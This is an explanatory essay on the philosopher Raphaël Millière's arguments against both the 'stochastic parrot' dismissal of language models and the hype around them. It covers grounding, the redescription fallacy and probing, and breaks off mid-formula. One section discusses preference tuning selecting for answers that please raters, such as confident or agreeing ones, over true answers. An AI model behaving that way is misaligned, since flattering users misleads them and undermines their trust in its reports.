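# Raphaël Millière on language models: against both "stochastic parrots" and hype

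## The two claims Millière rejects, and how he entered the debate

Raphaël Millière is a philosopher of artificial intelligence at the University of Oxford. Since 2020 he has written and spoken about large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM learns from very large amounts of text to assign probabilities to the next token. Much of Millière's work opposes two inferences about these systems. The first is that they can only predict tokens, since developers trained them to do that. The second is that they must think like people, since they talk like people.

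Both claims start from facts, since developers do train LLMs on prediction and LLMs do talk fluently. Millière also accepts that a given model may well be unable to reason, or may have some capacity that resembles a human one. He objects that neither the training task nor a fluent conversation is enough to show it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, divide the available evidence into facts about a model before training (its architecture, learning objective and data) and facts about the trained model (its behaviour and internal processing). People who argue from the training task use only the first kind. Those who argue from fluency consider only what the trained model writes, and often only the best samples.

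### How developers make a language model

LLMs do not work on words directly. Software first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a whole word or a fragment of one, so "tea" is usually a single token while a rare word splits into several. The model's task is then to estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, the quantity

P(token_i | token_1, token_2, ..., token_i-1)

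which reads: the probability that a certain token comes in position i, given all the tokens before it. Take the text "She put the kettle on and made a cup of". A model might give "tea" a probability of 0.81, "coffee" 0.11 and "cocoa" 0.03, and spread the remaining 0.05 over everything else in its vocabulary. (These numbers are invented.)

During training, the model makes such an estimate, and the training program compares it with the token that actually came next. The usual penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. The loss is about 0.21 if the text continued with "tea" and about 3.5 if it continued with "cocoa". An optimization algorithm then slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, to reduce the loss. Repeating this over an enormous number of examples improves the estimates without specifying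 how the network should arrive at them.

Almost all LLMs use an architecture called the transformer. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates that vector layer by layer. At each layer an "attention" mechanism mixes in information from other tokens, weighted by how relevant they are. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the model connect "it" with "class".

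To produce text, the model estimates probabilities for the next token, the software picks one token and adds it to the sequence, and the process repeats with the longer sequence. The software often picks at random, in proportion to the probabilities, rather than always taking the most probable token. The same prompt can therefore lead to quite different texts on different runs, which matters for the events of 2020.

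Everything so far describes pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in an internet-scale collection of text and code. This produces a base model, which Millière and Buckner describe as highly capable but hardly useful. It continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. If a user asks for a thank-you note to a neighbour, the base model may write the note, or it may add four more requests, as if the first came from a list of writing exercises.

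Developers turn a base model into a chatbot through post-training. They train it on selected examples of prompts and good responses, which teach it the format of a conversation. They then use human rankings of its answers to adjust it so that it favours helpful, honest and harmless ones. Developers also reward recent models for completing tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem correctly. So the claim that a model "was only ever trained to predict the next token" is true of base models, but not of the chatbots most people use.

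Millière entered the public debate because of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 as a base model. It had 175 billion parameters, or adjustable weights, compared with 1.5 billion for its predecessor GPT-2, and was trained on hundreds of billions of words. People were surprised that it could take on a new task from a short description or a few examples in the prompt, with no further training. But it had no settled role as an assistant, so users had to write an opening that would likely lead to the text they wanted.

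### Where Millière's position is found

Millière finished his doctorate at Oxford in 2020 and was a Presidential Scholar at Columbia University until 2023. According to the University of Oxford's *Raphaël Millière* page, he then lectured on the philosophy of AI at Macquarie University in Australia, and returned to Oxford in 2025 as an associate professor and a fellow of Jesus College. His other main subject is consciousness and self-consciousness. His research on AI includes experiments as well as philosophy. He has co-written papers on whether LLMs can serve as models of human analogical reasoning, and on how transformers learn to track which value belongs to which variable in a small computer program.

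Millière has argued his position in many places rather than in a single book or manifesto. His best-known public statement is a 2022 essay in the science magazine Nautilus, *Moving Beyond Mimicry in Artificial Intelligence*, in which he objects both to "AI evangelists" and to the reduction of language models to "stochastic parrots", the phrase that the linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues made famous. Much of the rest is in interviews and talks. His own list of these includes the podcasts Mindscape, Machine Learning Street Talk and The Inside View, and a talk at Congreso Futuro in Chile about how easily people read human psychological traits into chatbots. The Sentience Institute (2023) devoted part of an interview with him to the dangers of claiming too much or too little for language models. He has also argued his case on Twitter and later Bluesky. His academic papers supply the definitions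 and evidence that the short formats leave out.

The best-known example of the second inference came in June 2022, when the Google engineer Blake Lemoine announced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Asked about the case in Nautilus' *Does an AI's Ability to Talk Mean It's Conscious?* (2022), Millière said that talking to such a model and looking at its replies does not provide the right kind of evidence for consciousness. He already had some experience of how people react to machine-written text, having published some himself two years earlier.

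### The Daily Nous symposium of July 2020

In July 2020 the philosophy news site Daily Nous published *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*, a set of nine short pieces about the new model by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues. Millière wrote none of them, but he appears in the collection twice, each time as the person who had prompted GPT-3 to write something.

Millière first appears in the piece by Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh. He had prompted GPT-3 to write an essay on whether AI can be conscious, and Vallor used the result as evidence that the model understands nothing. She wrote that GPT-3 does not even know that to answer such a question "it can't randomly reverse its position every few sentences."

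Vallor argues that understanding is a labour rather than an act. People build up a view over time, defend it against objections, repair it when it fails, and answer to others who share their world. GPT-3 has no such history, because it composes each text afresh, with no tie to what it wrote before. The reversals in its essay are therefore to be expected, since it was not trying to defend anything. She adds that a machine would not need an animal's body to do this work, but that neither GPT-3 nor a larger version of it is built to do it.

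In *The Thoughts The Civilized Keep*, a longer version for the magazine Noema, Vallor also treats the ease with which GPT-3 completed the essay as a sign of missing understanding, since the model did not have to struggle towards a position that would hold. This makes the argument harder to test. If contradictions and effortless production both count against understanding, a consistent essay would not have helped GPT-3 either. Vallor could fairly reply that the two observations belong together, because the ease shows that no work took place and the contradictions show the result. Still, the argument depends mostly on the premise that understanding requires labour, and Millière's essay mainly illustrates that premise.

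The distinction has grown more important. Vallor expected GPT-3's "next, more powerful version" to fail in the same ways. For essays, this forecast has not held up, since LLMs in 2026 routinely keep to one thesis over many pages. That improvement doesn't affect her claim that understanding is a sustained social practice, but the claim now needs support other than the reversals.

After publication, readers began feeding the philosophers' pieces to GPT-3 and posting its responses. Daily Nous added several of these to the page, including one from Millière's Twitter account, which was his second appearance there. In it, GPT-3 produced the objection that human philosophers often wrongly assume that "all intelligent behavior is a form of reasoning". The response continued that although reasoning is at the core of most intelligent behaviour, such behaviour can also arise through other mechanisms.

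It is a good debating point, and a reader could easily think that whatever wrote it had followed the discussion and found a gap in it. The symposium page thus gave two impressions of the philosophical texts that GPT-3 had written at Millière's prompting. Vallor took one text as proof of an empty performance, while the other looked, at least on the surface, like a competent reply to her and her colleagues.

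Neither text is enough evidence for that. First, a person had chosen the reply. Zimmermann and colleagues note that people usually prompted the model a few times and posted the best result. If one output in five reads well, someone who tries five times has about a two-in-three chance (1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67) of getting at least one worth posting, and the public sees only that one. The effect was strong in 2020 because OpenAI had given relatively few people access, so many readers knew GPT-3 only through samples somebody else had picked. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Cambridge and one of the nine, warned of this and said that anyone who used the model directly would soon run into "non-sequiturs, howlers, and alien misunderstandings."

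It is also unclear whose opinion the reply expressed. It wasn't Millière's, since he had prompted it and passed it on, but it is hard to call it GPT-3's either. In one of the other replies on the page, the narrator is a computer that recognizes its own thought process in the philosophers' text, while in another, the speaker flatly denies being conscious or self-aware. Amanda Askell, a philosopher then working at OpenAI, explains in her contribution that GPT-3 learned from text by a great many different people and has no coherent identity or set of beliefs from one context to the next. It will speak well of science if the prompt introduces a Sarah who likes science, and dismiss it if the prompt introduces a Bob who thinks science is nonsense. This bears on Vallor's example as well. When a base model drifts between positions in an essay, the essay alone doesn't show whether the model is failing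 to keep track of an argument or continuing a text in which, as far as the prompt determines, either view could come next.

GPT-3's denial of consciousness ends with the statement that it is responding only "to defend my honor". The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles (2022), in *Inside the Mind of an AI*, treats that phrase as a typical slip. She argues that GPT-3 links words only to other words, never to a body or a world, and that its texts sooner or later show what she calls a "fragility of reference". She concedes that the phrase may have come from the prompt, which she could not see. Her conclusion is milder than Vallor's, since she thinks it is justified to speak of GPT-3 as having a kind of mind.

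### What Millière himself thought in 2020

Two months after the symposium, Millière set out his own view in Nautilus, in *Welcome to the Next Level of Bullshit* (2020). The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that a bullshitter, unlike a liar, does not care whether what he says is true. Millière called GPT-3 "an artificial bullshit engine". He wrote that it does not intend to deceive anyone but has no intrinsic concern for truth either. He had used an online service to get GPT-3 to write an impressive philosophical essay about itself, which he disclosed had involved "some cherry-picking over several trials". Colleagues told him that the essay could pass for the work of a first-year undergraduate.

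Vallor had used the same rude word in the symposium, and the two agree on a good deal. Millière doubted that GPT-3 represents the meanings of words as people do, because it had never seen or touched the things that words stand for, and he denied that it had the goals, beliefs and intentions that drive human speech. But while Vallor held that the model could not understand, Millière thought the answer depends largely on how much one requires of understanding. He also allowed that GPT-3 may have acquired "its own form of semantic competence", a grasp of meaning that differs from the human one. He was already warning against treating the model as a person while refusing to dismiss its abilities entirely, as he would in his later work.

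### Parrots, a chameleon and a long comment

The symposium also contains early versions of the images that would dominate the debate over the next few years. Regina Rini, a philosopher at York University in Toronto, imagined a near future in which people online no longer bother to check whether they are talking to a human or to "an all-electronic statistical parrot", the year before Bender and her colleagues published "stochastic parrot". Rini used the phrase in passing, and her view of GPT-3 was less dismissive than it suggests. She took the model to be a statistical abstraction from what millions of minds had written, neither a mind nor quite a machine. Justin Khoo of MIT, writing about free speech, developed the comparison further. He argued that bots speak only in the sense that parrots do, because they have no intention to communicate and do not know what thoughts their words express.

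David Chalmers of New York University thought GPT-3 looked "like a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents" rather than an agent with goals of its own. Millière's "stochastic chameleon" of 2022 is based on the same ability to adapt. Chalmers, too, called GPT-3's training mindless, but he did not infer that its results must be mindless. He thought a system needs some of the capacities of general intelligence to predict text really well, and he saw glimmers of them in GPT-3.

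The most technical objection came in a long reader comment, evidently by Cameron Buckner, later Millière's co-author. He complained that several of Zimmermann and colleagues had called GPT-3's processing mindless without much argument. He granted that the model's final layer could fairly be described as "just" predicting the next word, but said that the network first builds dozens of other representations of every word and of how the words relate to one another, which nobody in 2020 knew how to interpret. He did not claim that these representations amount to understanding, but he wanted philosophers to examine them before deciding whether they do.

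## The stochastic parrot: what Bender meant and what Millière disputes

The parrot comparison became famous in 2021 through *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, in which Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether language models could be too big. The comparison takes up one short passage, and much of the paper is about the environmental impact of training, biased and poorly collected data, and the risks of building ever larger models.

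People who call language models parrots may be making either of two complaints. One is that models repeat text they have memorized, and the other is that their text has no meaning, whether or not it is new. Either can be true without the other. An actor may recite a memorized speech and understand every word. A program that picks words at random from a dictionary will soon produce a sentence nobody has ever written, without meaning anything by it.

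The 2021 passage is mainly about meaning. Bender and colleagues describe a language model as a system that haphazardly joins sequences of linguistic forms from its training data, based on how likely the forms are to combine and without reference to their meaning. Because the forms can be short, such a system could still produce new sentences. Bender and colleagues also deny that a language model's text is grounded in an intention to communicate, a model of the world, or a model of what the reader is thinking. Their reason is that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

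Salvaggio (2026), who went through the passage line by line on his blog, defends that reason. The internet is full of people sharing thoughts, but he argues that the data hold only the words they used, not the intent behind them. A model can reproduce the form of communication without taking part in it, just as "a dog can go to church, but it cannot be Catholic." He finds the claim about the reader's state of mind harder to defend, because companies now adjust models to suit an imagined reader.

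### Bender and Koller's octopus

The fullest argument for the claim about meaning is a year older than the parrot. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system that learns only from text has no way to learn meaning, however much text it gets. The argument has four premises:

1. Form is any observable realization of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth.
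2. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language.
3. A language model trains only on predicting strings, so its data contain form and nothing else.
4. Form alone doesn't carry enough information for a learner to work out the relation in the second premise.

They make the second premise precise by defining meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents. Each pair (e, i) matches an expression with an intent it can evoke, and to understand e is to retrieve i. They distinguish this from conventional meaning, which stays constant across all uses of an expression. Conventional meaning also needs a link to something beyond language, such as a way to test whether a sentence is true in a model of the world.

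The first three premises are largely definitions, so the argument depends on the fourth, which Bender and Koller support with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but is good at statistics and learns to predict how B will answer A. One day O cuts the cable and starts replying in B's place.

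O manages small talk, because it mostly has to be coherent and friendly. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's turned out. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but B often answered similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A finds the reply meaningful, although in Bender and Koller's view she has supplied all the meaning herself. Later, a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and asks for help making a weapon. O cannot help, and would be found out if A survived. Bender and Koller also gave GPT-2 the bear emergency as a prompt, and it generated the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

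The story contains two separate claims. The first is that O could not pick out a coconut placed in front of him. The second is that O's messages will eventually go wrong. The second claim has held up poorly. Chatbots in 2026 give sensible advice about bears, and Millière and Buckner report that LLMs reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests. But good advice about sticks does not show that the system that wrote it has any connection to sticks. The chatbots' success therefore doesn't refute the first claim, but it removes the support that the predicted failure was supposed to provide.

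Bender and Koller also limit their argument to systems that learn only by predicting strings, a restriction that later debates often overlook. They imagine a model that trains on all the Java code on GitHub and then has to execute a program. They call the test ridiculous, since the model has never seen what any program does when it runs. But they accept an objection from colleagues that this code includes unit tests, which state what output a program should give for a given input. A learner whose developers had equipped it to interpret those tests would have "partial grounding in addition to the form." They likewise exempt systems that train on reading comprehension questions, because such data specify how pieces of text relate in meaning. By their own account, then, their 2020 argument does not settle whether chatbots that have gone through post-training can learn meaning.

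### The chameleon

In a 2022 Nautilus essay, Millière credits the parrot metaphor with tempering the hype about language models and drawing attention to serious ethical concerns about putting them into consumer products. He also agrees with much of the reasoning behind it. He writes that children learn words by interacting with the world and with adults, and that in the process they form lasting goals, beliefs and memories, which AI models in 2022 still largely lacked.

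Millière objects that "mere" parrots would only repeat. Language models write sentences that nobody has written before, and they can use a word just invented and defined in the prompt. He adds examples from DALL-E 2, an OpenAI model that makes images from descriptions. It could produce images of a confused grizzly bear in calculus class or, in the style of an old photograph, a 1920s airship shaped like a pig. OpenAI had not published the training data, so Millière could say only that close matches were highly unlikely to be in it. He was very probably right about the pig-shaped airship, but the invented words are better evidence because a person can make one up on the spot and know that it was not in the training data.

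Millière proposes the term "stochastic chameleons" instead, because the models adapt to the prompt as a chameleon blends into its surroundings, rather than repeating stock phrases. Given the opening of a Jane Austen novel, a model continues with a paragraph that sounds like Austen but appears nowhere in her books. If the prompt comes from the message board 4chan, the model produces abuse. Millière thinks this adaptability makes the models both impressive and potentially harmful.

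Millière points out that mimicry requires neither intelligence nor agency, so replacing the parrot with another mimic does not imply that language models are intelligent. A cuttlefish reproduces the shades around it on its skin, which amounts to finding the region in the space of colours that matches its surroundings. A language model also solves a matching problem, in the abstract space of its token vectors, which engineers call its latent space. The prompt determines which region the model draws on. Neither the cuttlefish nor the model has to do the careful analysis that a human forger of Austen would.

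Millière then asks whether this account is complete, and leaves the question open. Good enough mimicry looks just like intelligent behaviour. When a model solves a mathematics problem step by step, it seems to fit the problem's details into abstract templates, which some people would count as a very preliminary ingredient of intelligence. He wants clearer definitions and more research on what happens inside the models before anyone decides.

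The chameleon metaphor answers the complaint about repetition well but does little against the complaint about meaning, since a chameleon that turns green on a leaf is not saying anything about the leaf. In 2022 Millière noted that researchers mean different things by "grounding" and risk talking past each other, but his case against the parrot was mostly about novelty. By 2026 the emphasis had changed, with Millière and Buckner writing in a note to their survey that the "core concern" of Bender and colleagues is linguistic meaning rather than rote memorization.

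### Why a language model is not a lookup table

The same survey discusses memorization through a 1981 thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block. He imagined a machine, "Blockhead", that holds an intelligent conversation by searching a database of all possible exchanges and returning the stored reply. Block wanted to show that a machine could pass the Turing test without being intelligent. If LLMs were Blockheads, their fluency would be evidence only about the people who filled the database.

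An LLM cannot work by looking up stored sequences, because there are too many to store. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible sequences of 20 tokens. Even if only one in 10^60 of them made sense, a database of the sensible ones would need 10^34 entries, and GPT-3 has fewer than 2 × 10^11 weights. A network of that size can respond sensibly to new text only by finding regularities that hold across many texts. Millière and Buckner accept that LLMs memorize some passages word for word. But they also cite Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), who found outputs that are absent from the training data, and Morris and colleagues (2025), who found that a model's capacity to memorize is limited.

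Bender and Koller come close to the Blockhead picture when they consider whether O might get by on enough text. They reply that people always have new things to say, so O "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs." Yet they had already allowed that O could write new sentences of the kind B used to write. A learner that can do this has picked up patterns it can apply to messages it has never seen, and how far such patterns extend is an empirical question.

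A more careful sceptic can accept that models produce new text and still hold that they succeed only on cases similar to their training examples. Millière and Buckner take this view seriously because superficially rewording a task can make a model's performance collapse. Even if a model generalizes well, its words might not refer to anything.

### How a model's internal states could be about the world

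Millière gives his answer on meaning in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), a paper he wrote with the philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo. It starts from an older puzzle by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. Suppose you know no Chinese and try to learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more characters, and you never reach the things they stand for. LLMs compute with vectors rather than dictionary symbols, but they seem to be in the same position.

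Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that researchers call grounding: referential, sensorimotor, relational, communicative and epistemic. They concentrate on referential grounding, which is whatever makes an internal state refer to a particular thing, such as dogs or uranium. They leave aside whether LLMs understand anything or have minds. They think a state can refer to dogs even in a system that understands nothing.

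Referential grounding has two conditions. First, the state must carry information about the thing through some causal chain, which text can supply. When it rains, people notice and write about it, their sentences end up in the training data, and training changes the model's weights. The chain is long and runs entirely through other people, but a person who has only read about quarks or ancient cities depends on similar ones. In a later blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that depending entirely on such chains makes language models substantially different from animals.

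The second condition is a history of selection, meaning that evolution, learning or training must have kept the state because of the information it carried. Information alone is not enough, because a state that merely correlates with something can't be wrong about it. Millière and Buckner give the example of a frog in which flies set off a certain neural state, and bees occasionally do too. One could say that the state means "fly or bee" and is always correct. To say that the frog has made a mistake about the bee, one needs a reason why the state is supposed to detect flies. The usual reason is that the state exists today because detecting flies fed the frog's ancestors.

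Pretraining usually does not provide such a history. Suppose that many people online think Sydney is the capital of Australia. A model that predicts text does best if it writes "Sydney" wherever those people would have written it. This training favours states that track what people write, whether or not it is true. Tuning on human preferences, the part of post-training in which people rank answers, can change that. If the raters want accurate answers and check them, the tuning favours "Canberra" and the states that helped the model give that answer.

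Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument concedes a good deal to the sceptic. At the start of the parrot paper, Bender and colleagues name BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3, among others. These models learned by predicting text, and on Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument, most of their internal states would not be about the world. The two make a tentative exception for closed domains such as board games, where keeping track of the board helps a model predict legal moves. Otherwise, they disagree with the 2021 passage mainly about the chatbots that came later.

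Other philosophers defend the claim that an LLM's words have meaning without appealing to its internal states. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), whose argument Millière and Buckner discuss, rely on Saul Kripke's theory that a name refers through a chain of uses that goes back to when it was introduced. People can refer to someone by name even if most of what they believe about that person is false, so an LLM that belongs to the same chain might refer too. Kripke required each speaker to intend to use the name for the same thing as earlier speakers, and it is unclear whether an LLM can intend anything. Pepp (2025) drops that requirement and argues that mechanical repetition can pass reference on. If she is right, even a system that parrots words, in the ordinary sense, could refer to things.

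### Does preference tuning select for truth or for approval?

Raters reward the answer they like best, which is not always the true one. If they believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the tuning will favour "Sydney", and the model's surviving internal states will track the raters' opinion. A model could likewise learn that people prefer confident answers, or answers that agree with them. This is a serious problem for Coelho Mollo and Millière, whose argument requires truth to be part of why a state survived.

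I think the objection narrows their conclusion without defeating it. When raters know the answer or look it up, they approve a true answer because it is true, so truth affects the model through their approval. When they can't tell, as with a long technical answer outside their field, the link between truth and approval is weak or missing. A chatbot's states could then be about the world on some subjects and about what pleases people on others. Developers also use rewards that don't depend on approval, such as whether a program the model wrote passes its tests. Bender and Koller had already accepted unit tests as partial grounding, so both sides could agree on this case, though it concerns what programs do and has little bearing on subjects like dogs or rainstorms.

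In a November 2024 lecture, quoted in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, Bender said that when an LLM's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 ball, a toy that gives random answers. This is false as a claim about accuracy, since LLMs improve with training and do better on some subjects than others, unlike a Magic 8 ball. She may have meant that nothing in the system aims at truth. Coelho Mollo and Millière deny this for tuned models, though the approval objection gives her some support.

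Two readers of the blog post criticised it from another angle. Wolfgang Stegemann objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that a more complicated causal chain does not change that. Wojciech Kryszak asked how a tuned LLM differs from an ordinary industrial controller, which people also adjust until it does its job. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept both comparisons, because they never claimed that a state with content brings understanding with it. But then it is fair to ask what referential grounding is worth if it is not evidence of understanding, an objection raised in *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023). Grounding at least allows a model's state to be correct or mistaken about something outside text, but it does not give the model an intent to communicate, which Bender and Koller put at the centre of their definition.

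### Bender's clarification of 2026

Millière has criticized Bender's arguments in several places, but the two do not appear to have had a direct exchange. Her nearest thing to a reply is a May 2026 post, *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, which answers critics in general. She writes that the phrase is a description, not an argument or an empirical hypothesis. She also points out that "stochastic" already implies novel output, since a system that samples at random will not just replay its data.

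Bender is right about novelty, and the objection in Millière's 2022 essay doesn't apply to the phrase as she intended it. Her first point is harder to accept in full. It explains why an impressive benchmark score can't refute the description by itself. But a description can be false, and this one includes the claim that models work without reference to meaning, which she and Koller had argued for. She also comes close to a hypothesis in Bender (2026), published in *Artificial Intelligence*, where she offers "an alternative hypothesis" to the claim that LLMs reason, namely that the system models the distribution of word forms and people interpret the result as reasoning.

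Bender's co-author Margaret Mitchell (2026) explains in *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot* that the phrase was meant to name a logical mistake, inferring intelligence from fluent language. Millière also rejects that inference. In a June 2026 interview with IEEE Spectrum, summarized in AInauten's *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on “Stochastic Parrots”*, Bender said that the label applied to language models that generate text, not to AI as a whole, and that she did not mean it as an insult.

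Bender and Millière still disagree about images. In the May post, Bender allows that models trained on both images and text may meet her definition of understanding in a very thin sense. This follows from her work with Koller, which treats meaning as a link between words and something outside language, since a picture of a dog is outside language. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to have states about things in the world. On their view, a text-only model can have states about dogs if its tuning selected those states for getting facts about dogs right. A model that also takes in pictures may have learned only which patterns of pixels go with which words. Attaching a language model to a robot that carries out its commands does not help either if the model learns nothing from the result.

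They do see more promise in recent robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language, movement and success at a task. This training preserves some internal states because they helped the robot bring about a certain result in the world. Bender and Millière could therefore rank the same two systems in opposite ways. For Bender, an image-text model without the right kind of tuning might have a thin sort of understanding, while a well-tuned model trained without images might still have only form to work with. For Millière, the first might have no grounding in the world, while the second might be grounded.

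## "Just autocomplete": does the training task settle what a model can do?

The dispute with Bender is mainly about meaning. A more common dismissal covers every ability at once: LLMs are "just autocomplete", a bigger version of the phone feature that suggests the next word. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, call such claims "Justaism" and complain that they rarely name the capacity that LLMs are supposed to lack. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

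1. Developers train LLMs to predict the next token.
2. So all that a trained LLM does is predict the next token.
3. A system that only predicts tokens cannot reason.
4. So LLMs cannot reason.

Millière and Buckner reject the step from line 1 to line 2, and they won't accept line 3 without evidence. Every LLM, including a chatbot, takes in tokens and returns probabilities for the next one. If that is what "only predicts" means, line 2 is true, but line 3 needs separate support because many different processes could take place between input and output. If "only predicts" means instead that the model relies on surface statistics about words, line 3 is plausible, but line 2 no longer follows from how developers trained the model.

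Because of this ambiguity, critics took the computer scientist Murray Shanahan to be dismissing LLMs when he wrote that many tasks "can be reduced to next-token prediction". Shanahan (2024) replies in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* that he never meant "just" in that sense, and that "cast as" would have been better than "reduced to".

### The redescription fallacy

Millière and Buckner call the mistake the redescription fallacy and define it in two ways. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part I* (2024) defines it as arguing that a system can't have a cognitive capacity simply because a less abstract description, such as next-token prediction, statistics or linear algebra, also fits it. By the same logic, a piano could not produce harmony, since it is a collection of hammers striking strings, and a brain could not think, since it is a collection of neurons firing.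 Such an argument is valid only with evidence that a system of that kind cannot implement the capacity. This version of the fallacy is aimed at line 3.

The 2026 version is narrower and targets line 2. Millière and Buckner now define the fallacy as inferring that LLMs only predict tokens, and so cannot reason, from the fact that pretraining minimizes prediction error. They argue that this inference is mistaken because it ignores post-training, which optimizes a model for other things, and because it treats the learning objective as a complete description of the trained system.

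The point about post-training is correct but less important. Hussain and colleagues make it too, and add that pretraining still uses the vast majority of the data and computing power. A critic could therefore say that post-training only polishes an autocomplete system. The point also doesn't apply to a base model such as GPT-3. Confusing the training objective with its result is the more basic mistake, because it would be a mistake even if developers did no post-training.

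Millière usually explains this to general audiences with an analogy to evolution. In *Raphaël Millière on How Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, a 2023 Mindscape podcast episode with the physicist Sean Carroll, he noted that one can think of evolution as maximizing inclusive genetic fitness, roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes. He said it would still be weird to claim that he was only maximizing his genetic fitness when he talked to Carroll, and therefore wasn't thinking. He suggested that a model may need sophisticated capacities to predict text well in every context, from Wikipedia to fiction to online discussions, but called this an open empirical question.

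In Sentience Institute's *Raphaël Millière on large language models* (2023), he gave a similar answer to the phrase "fancy auto complete". He said that models predict the next word better than people do, and that they presumably had to learn a lot about grammar and the world to do this. He added that they are severely limited.

This positive argument needs care because it too uses the training task to infer what the model has probably learned. A model can achieve low prediction error through one general ability or thousands of small tricks, and the error alone doesn't show which.

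The autocomplete argument also leaves out the tools connected to the model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) accepts that current LLMs are next-token predictors at the level of mechanism, but recommends specifying the whole deployed system, including its tools. In one example, GeneGPT, a program that let a language model query genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark, while LLMs without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. This result reveals little about what happens inside the model, but it shows that the training objective can be a poor guide to what a product can do.

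### How far the comparison with natural selection goes

Millière and Buckner refer readers to Grzankowski, Downes and Forber's *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024, published in Inquiry in 2025) for a fuller version of the evolutionary analogy. The three philosophers first argue that if the aim is to say what an LLM really does, "number cruncher" is an even more reductive description than "next token predictor". They think people reject that label because developers adjusted the numbers for a purpose, prediction, but if that purpose counts, later purposes should count too.

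They illustrate this with two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its manufacturer started adding colours and moulds for children. WD-40 began as a product to displace water from machine parts. They say it is still just a water displacer, even though many people use it as a lubricant, because the manufacturer has largely left the formula alone. A chatbot resembles Play-Doh because its developers went on to optimize it for answering questions. By the same test, though, GPT-3 resembles WD-40. People used it to write essays, but OpenAI had optimized it only for prediction.

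Their other argument does apply to base models. The "gene's-eye view" in biology, which Richard Dawkins popularized, holds that natural selection acts only on genes. Critics reply that biologists must also consider how genes work together in a genome and how whole organisms interact with their surroundings. Grzankowski and colleagues see a parallel in LLMs. Next-token prediction is how a model assembles a text, but it does not explain how the model learned the structure of sentences and paragraphs. They imagine one LLM trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so prediction can't explain why only the first can name the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s.

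A critic can easily answer that example by pointing out that the training data differ, since one model predicts text about baseball and the other text about baking. Grzankowski and colleagues also draw a formal link between evolution and reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries out responses and the successful ones gain weight, much as successful types spread through a population. But in pretraining, when the model learns to predict text, the training program already has the correct token, so the model doesn't learn by trying out tokens. The link therefore fits parts of post-training better than pretraining.

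Hussain and colleagues, who joke that humans are "just next-child producers", mention further differences. Our ancestors may have had a richer environment than online text, and they had to compete for resources. The blogger Scott Alexander, who uses the analogy in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, concedes that it mixes up two levels. In his view, evolution corresponds to the companies that design AI models, and next-token prediction to the way a brain learns by predicting what it will sense next.

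The analogy still supports the modest conclusion that a simple objective doesn't have to produce a simple system, but it can't show that pretraining has produced a complex one. Natural selection also produced bacteria, which reproduce very successfully without reasoning. Someone who commits the redescription fallacy may still be right that a particular model can't reason. In their 2024 paper, Millière and Buckner therefore propose treating the view that LLMs merely retrieve memorized text as a null hypothesis, which researchers should try to refute with evidence.

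### Testing for a representation: "The keys to the cabinet"

Much of that evidence has to come from inside the model. Millière and Buckner (2024) point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* that one could in principle write down an entire LLM as a mathematical function and still not know why it behaves as it does in a given case. To explain the behaviour, researchers need to find the parts of the model responsible for it and see how altering those parts changes it.

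Often they are looking for a representation, an internal state that stands for something. Millière and Buckner draw three tests from mainstream philosophical theories. The state has to carry information about the thing, the system has to use that information, and it has to be possible for the state to be wrong. They illustrate the tests with grammatical number. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". A model that only matches the verb to the nearest noun, "cabinet", will choose "is".

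To test whether a model's activations, the vectors it computes at some layer, contain information about whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, researchers record them for many sentences of each kind. They then train a probe, a simple classifier, to tell the two groups apart, and check it on new sentences. In the simplest case, the probe is a direction w in the space of activations. For an activation h, it computes w · h and classifies the subject as plural if the result is positive and singular if it is negative.

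A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word.

The test for use therefore requires an intervention. Researchers can erase what the probe reads by removing the part of the activation that lies along w:

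h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

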